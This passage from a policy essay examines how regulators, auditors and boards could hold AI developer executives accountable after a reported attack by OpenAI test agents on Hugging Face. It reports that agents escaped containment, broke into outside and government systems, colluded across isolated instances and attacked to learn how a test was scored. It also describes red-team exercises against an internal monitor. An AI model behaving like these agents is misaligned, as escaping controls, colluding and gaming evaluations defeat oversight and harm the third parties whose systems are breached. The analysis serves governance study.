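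- In September members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of the month, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced.
- In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.
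- By early November Delaware had served its own subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
- On 16 November California sued.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges intrusions into foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on these allegations.

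California sued OpenAI's foundation, the company and 100 unnamed defendants, but did not name any executive. It blames an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's directors can therefore respond by promising to change the culture, much as Silicon Valley Bank's directors could promise better processes.

The state is asking a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by the foundation and one by the company, the total penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for every Californian whom OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million people. The court's orders could matter more than the money, because a ban on certain tests could delay the company's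 next models.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems, which weakens the case for blaming one chief executive but does not explain why OpenAI resumed testing three days after its agents crashed a server.

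### Who left OpenAI?

Several prominent people left OpenAI in 2026, but the publicly stated reasons do not include a demand from an authority. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in early July that he was leaving, as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. He told them before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused his departure. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, also left in July because of a chronic illness. Capital's *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă* describes the exit of Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, as part of a chain of departures before the planned share listing.

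In October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company had accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They published a letter answering the allegations, and OpenAI responded with a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, then resigned in protest and wrote that the company was not careful enough. Of these departures, his is the most clearly linked to OpenAI's safety problems, but he left as a critic of the company.

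Several people left around the time of the attack, so a count of departures could overstate the authorities' influence. These departures more closely resemble those the Foster School found at companies that manipulated their accounts, where finance chiefs had often left before the manipulation began. If people who care about safety leave and those who made the decisions stay, an inquiry could make the leadership less careful.

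It is still early to judge the inquiries. California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and nobody has yet penalised the company for it. Boeing kept Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive for nine months after regulators grounded the 737 MAX. A court order that stopped OpenAI's main research would better test whether its directors would keep Altman.

### Approving, licensing and suing executives

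Crowell & Moring's account of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, mentions risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation, but no power over individual executives. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not give anyone such a power either. Earlier proposals and laws in other industries suggest three ways to create one.

A regulator could approve senior executives before they take office, as under Britain's Senior Managers Regime for banks. One named person would then be responsible for keeping models contained during tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, an investigator could have started by asking what that person knew on 27 June and whether resuming the tests was reasonable. But approval before appointment would not affect executives already in office, so the law would have to cover them too. At Meta, the regulator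 would also need to suspend Zuckerberg's voting rights.

Licensing applies to the company, but a licence could include conditions about who runs it, such as a regulator's veto over new chief executives. Altman himself recommended to the Senate in May 2023 that an agency license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of developers that broke its rules. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. But revoking the licence of a company with a billion users would be so disruptive that the threat might not be credible. A threat to suspend one product or one kind of research would be more credible.

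Personal liability holds executives responsible for their own failures but leaves them in office. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have exposed executives to perjury charges for false safety certifications. Legislators removed the criminal penalties before passing the bill. Britain's Online Safety Act already lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require a company to name a senior manager who can face prosecution if the company fails to answer a request for information. A similar duty might have helped Bonta, who complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

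Florida has tried to make Altman personally liable under existing law. In June 2026 it sued him and five OpenAI entities over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that he and the company ignored repeated warnings from experts. The case does not concern the intrusions. Altman could still run OpenAI if Florida wins. Companies also often insure executives or cover their legal costs, which weakens the deterrent, whereas a ban cannot be passed on to an insurer.

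### Objections to a removal power

The most serious objection is that a government could use the power to remove executives against those who criticise it. In 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. With a legal power of removal, he might not have needed the board's agreement.

Hearings and court appeals like those in American bank law would limit this danger. An independent agency would help too, but independence is hard to guarantee. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. State attorneys general are also politicians, though the states investigating OpenAI include both Republican Alabama and Democratic California, which makes a purely partisan motive less likely. It would be safer to let the regulator only bring charges and have a judge decide, but that would be slower, and a chief executive could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

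Others may object that very few people can run a frontier AI company. Nvidia's share price suggests that investors thought Huang hard to replace, but they were estimating his value to the company, not to the public. A chief executive who takes large risks with other people's safety may be worth a great deal to shareholders. Boards can also train deputies so that there are more candidates to choose from, and a regulator could require this without removing anyone.

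The shortage may be worse among the people who manage safety. The lowest-rated English hospitals had far more vacant executive posts than the highest-rated ones. If the head of safety were most likely to lose their career after an accident, good candidates might refuse the job. Liability should therefore fall mainly on executives with the authority to stop a test, who do not always have "safety" in their title.

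Removing one person may also leave the causes in place. Boeing replaced its chief executive in 2019 and still delivered an aircraft with missing bolts four years later. At OpenAI the known failures involved the test environment, the monitoring and the decision to continue, and a new chief executive would inherit all three. A regulator could instead keep a restriction in place until the company has fixed the problem, whoever is in charge, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo. Directors could not then get the restriction lifted by dismissing a scapegoat, but they would also have less reason to dismiss a chief executive who is to blame.

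The threat of removal could also encourage staff to hide problems. Suppose that an executive who reports an incident faces a penalty R. One who conceals it faces a larger penalty H, but only if someone finds out, which happens with probability q. Reporting is the safer choice when:

R < q × H

If one in five hidden incidents is discovered, the penalty for concealment has to be more than five times the penalty for reporting to deter concealment. That is impossible if both lead to dismissal. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but many of the 80 incidents may have had no outside victim to notice them, and California learned the number from OpenAI.

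Aviation reduces this problem by making R very small. American pilots who accidentally break a rule generally escape a penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. An AI regulator could likewise waive penalties for honest reports and reserve removal for executives who conceal incidents or ignore repeated warnings, much as American bank law requires dishonesty or disregard before an executive can be removed. It would also have to protect employees who report incidents, because executives cannot report incidents that staff are afraid to tell them about.

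## Could independent auditors force a change of leadership at an AI developer?

No outside auditor can dismiss the head of an AI developer. The audit arrangements that companies and governments have made so far are meant to get problems fixed rather than replace people. An auditor could still give directors evidence against an executive, but only after learning who knew about a problem and who could have stopped it. Learning this depends heavily on what the company's employees are free to say.

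### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

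The committee lets an auditor report to directors without going through the chief executive, much as an audit committee does for financial auditors. But the government neither appoints the auditor nor prescribes a method, as Business Standard notes, so each company chooses both. American law requires independent directors to choose a company's financial auditor, but no such law stops an AI developer's managers from choosing who checks their safeguards.

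The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

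On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has written the standards for the audit, and the committee may have little to review at its first meeting. Still, the deadlines let outsiders check whether the companies kept their promises.

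### Audit laws in Illinois and California

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual safety audits from 2028, so a developer could not abandon them when they became inconvenient, as it could under the accord. It will be more than a year before anyone can see how these audits affect a company's leadership.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models, with developers getting some protection from lawsuits in return. AB 1405, as first drafted, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws California adopted in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

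Validating auditors should make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified friend. But the developer could still pick the most lenient of the qualified auditors, so an auditor who wanted to keep the client would be tempted to be lenient, as financial auditors are.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic started with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space and company computers at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators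 could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which analyses models' inner workings; and Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. The table compares some of the terms that he and Reuters describe.

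| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, after redactions that it can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
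| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, after redactions; nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Some of its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence for it. Neither company's terms, as Reuters and Mowshowitz describe them, require it to delay a model or discipline anyone after an unfavourable report.

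The evaluators differ in how much they depend on the companies they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria, including that evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has more to lose than METR does from a dispute with the company.

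An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on that developer for future access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several developers, METR acknowledged that it relied on good working relationships and that this had affected its judgement calls. For instance, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

### What METR's reviews have judged

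METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August 2026, is the best-known outside review of an AI developer's failure. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

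METR's report investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so a board would learn much more from it about what the agents were trying to do than about whether Altman had done his job. To judge its executives, the board would need answers to other questions, such as who decided to resume testing after the agents had crashed a server, and what that person knew. The report makes those questions harder to avoid because it independently established how serious the incident was.

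METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to an adverse audit finding, since they compare the company's claims with the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems doing AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Alongside the review, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that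 Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, the executive responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, replied the same day. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The immediate result of the finding was his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. McCandlish is also one of the seven founders who share control of Anthropic's special voting share, so he would be unusually hard to dismiss over a finding against the company's scaling policy.

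That outcome may be reasonable. METR called it "plausible" that the models had crossed a threshold, which is far from showing that somebody hid it. Researchers can honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold, and a board that dismissed people over every disagreement would soon struggle to find anyone willing to write risk reports.

At least one outside review has judged an AI executive personally, when the law firm WilmerHale considered whether Altman's conduct had justified his dismissal. Companies do not usually ask evaluators such as METR to judge executives. But Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give WilmerHale's investigators information confidentially, which could have kept witnesses from coming forward.

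### From a finding to an executive

Suppose a developer announces before releasing a model that a separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and blocks dangerous actions. Some months later, an outside auditor finds that the monitor was switched off for a fifth of the model's users. The table shows the stages by which this hypothetical finding could lead to an executive's removal.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it could stop there |
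|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The auditor compares the promise with the monitor's logs | The logs lie outside the agreed scope |
| Report | The auditor takes the finding to the board committee | Managers dispute the test, or the auditor softens the finding to keep its access |
| Repair | The company switches the monitor back on | The committee considers the matter closed |
| Blame | Somebody establishes who knew and who could have acted | The auditor has no mandate to ask, or the records show only a shared mistake |
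| Decision | The full board votes to dismiss the executive | Directors owe the executive their seats, or fear that staff will leave |
| Aftermath | The dismissal lasts | Whoever controls the board reverses it |

Auditors can discover problems if they have access. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a three-week exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Weaknesses in a monitor do not prove that anyone broke a promise, but an auditor with the same access could check whether the monitor was running at all.

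Managers have a fair amount of room to dispute a complicated finding. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure test results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. An executive could accept that a safeguard failed in the auditor's test but deny that it would fail in ordinary use. It is harder to dispute that a monitor was switched off, so an auditor who wants to hold somebody responsible should look first for promises that anyone can check.

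The finding would most likely lead to a repair and nothing more. The accord requires the committee to make sure the company fixes problems, and switching the monitor back on would do that. The directors could report a success, and they would have no obvious reason to ask why the monitor had been off.

To implicate a person, the finding would have to show four things:

- The executive made the promise, or approved the release on the strength of it.
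- The executive knew the monitor was off, or had ignored warnings that it was.
- The executive had the authority to fix the monitor or delay the release.
- The executive had no good reason for going ahead, such as a second safeguard that did the same work.

An auditor threatens an executive most when its evidence lets directors compare what happened with what they were told. If an engineer changed a setting by mistake and nobody noticed for a month, the company has a bad process. If the head of safety wrote to the chief executive that a safety monitor was off for some users, and the chief executive approved the release two days later, there is evidence against the chief executive personally. The case becomes much stronger if the chief executive told the directors five days after that approval that every safeguard was working, since OpenAI's board gave a lack of candour as its reason for dismissing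 Sam Altman in 2023.

Evaluators will seldom find such a sequence of emails by testing models. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's evaluators has access to Slack, where employees message one another. Evaluators also cannot compel testimony. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel it from executives in its investigation of AI companies, so evidence against a person is more likely to come from a regulator that follows up an auditor's finding.

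Even when the evidence is good, a subordinate may lose their job instead of the chief executive. The chief executive can dismiss a head of safety without a board vote and describe the dismissal to the committee as a remedy. Similarly, finance chiefs at companies with accounting irregularities were at greater risk of losing their jobs when a founder remained in charge.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

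At the start of October, shortly after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company intellectual property.

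In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three former employees said their dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that if a company promises to share information with evaluators and then dismisses people for allegedly doing so, its employees will conclude that sharing is dangerous. The three writers, who say they have worked inside a frontier laboratory and help whistleblowers, are not neutral in this dispute. But their argument doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals, because employees who believe Korbak's account have a reason to keep quiet whether or not it is true.

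OpenAI rejects that account. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific.

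Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the researchers have given only their own side. A company may have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, including someone whose work involves evaluators. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR.

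The terms for Apollo may nevertheless discourage the conversations auditors need. OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A company with valuable secrets has some reason to control who discusses them. But the rule could deter an employee who wants to report a superior, because OpenAI would learn of the contact before the employee could discuss the complaint with Apollo.

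A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much such a list could matter. Suppose 20 employees know that a safeguard has failed, and each has a 10 percent chance of telling an evaluator, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them speaks is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of speaking, the chance that at least one of the 20 speaks falls to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If only three can talk freely and the rest stay silent, the chance is 27 percent without the added fear and 14 percent with it. In this example the list lowers the chance more than the fear does, because an evaluator needs only one person to speak and can usually find one among 20.

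The ban on retaliation in California's SB 53 covers only reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee might be safer taking a concern to the attorney general. The engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant got results by going to the regulator.

### Proposals for stronger audits

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy until 2024, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for auditing AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he and his colleagues published in January 2026, proposes that auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditors would assess the organisation as well as its models, which would make their work more like a bank examiner's.

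The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest is a limited audit over a fixed period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The level matters for judging executives because an auditor who relies on documents from managers can test whether a process exists, but will seldom catch a manager who lies about it. Brundage and colleagues also want safeguards against conflicts of interest.

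On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Of these measures, private interviews would most help an auditor distinguish a careless process from a careless executive, but OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts them.

Both sets of proposals focus more on how to obtain an honest finding than on what should happen to the people responsible. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides on a release. Engineers need this cycle, and they might report fewer problems if every failed test put somebody's career at risk. But a chief executive can repeat it indefinitely without having to ask why the same kind of problem keeps returning. An auditor could record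 repeated failures and, after the second or third, ask the board committee to investigate the managers in charge.

The committee would be more likely to act if a bad audit cost the company money. A listed company needs a clean opinion on its accounts, whereas an AI developer can sell a model whatever its evaluators conclude. Brundage has suggested that insurers, investors and large customers could demand audits. If an insurer doubled a developer's premium after a bad report, or a government department stopped buying its models, directors would have a reason to ask who was responsible.

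The nuclear industry's insurer also charges more for plants with poor grades, but Philadelphia Electric's leaders left only after INPO wrote to the directors, and while the regulator was keeping Peach Bottom closed. An AI evaluator could write a similar letter to a board committee under the accord, but at present the company would probably still be selling its models while the directors considered the letter.
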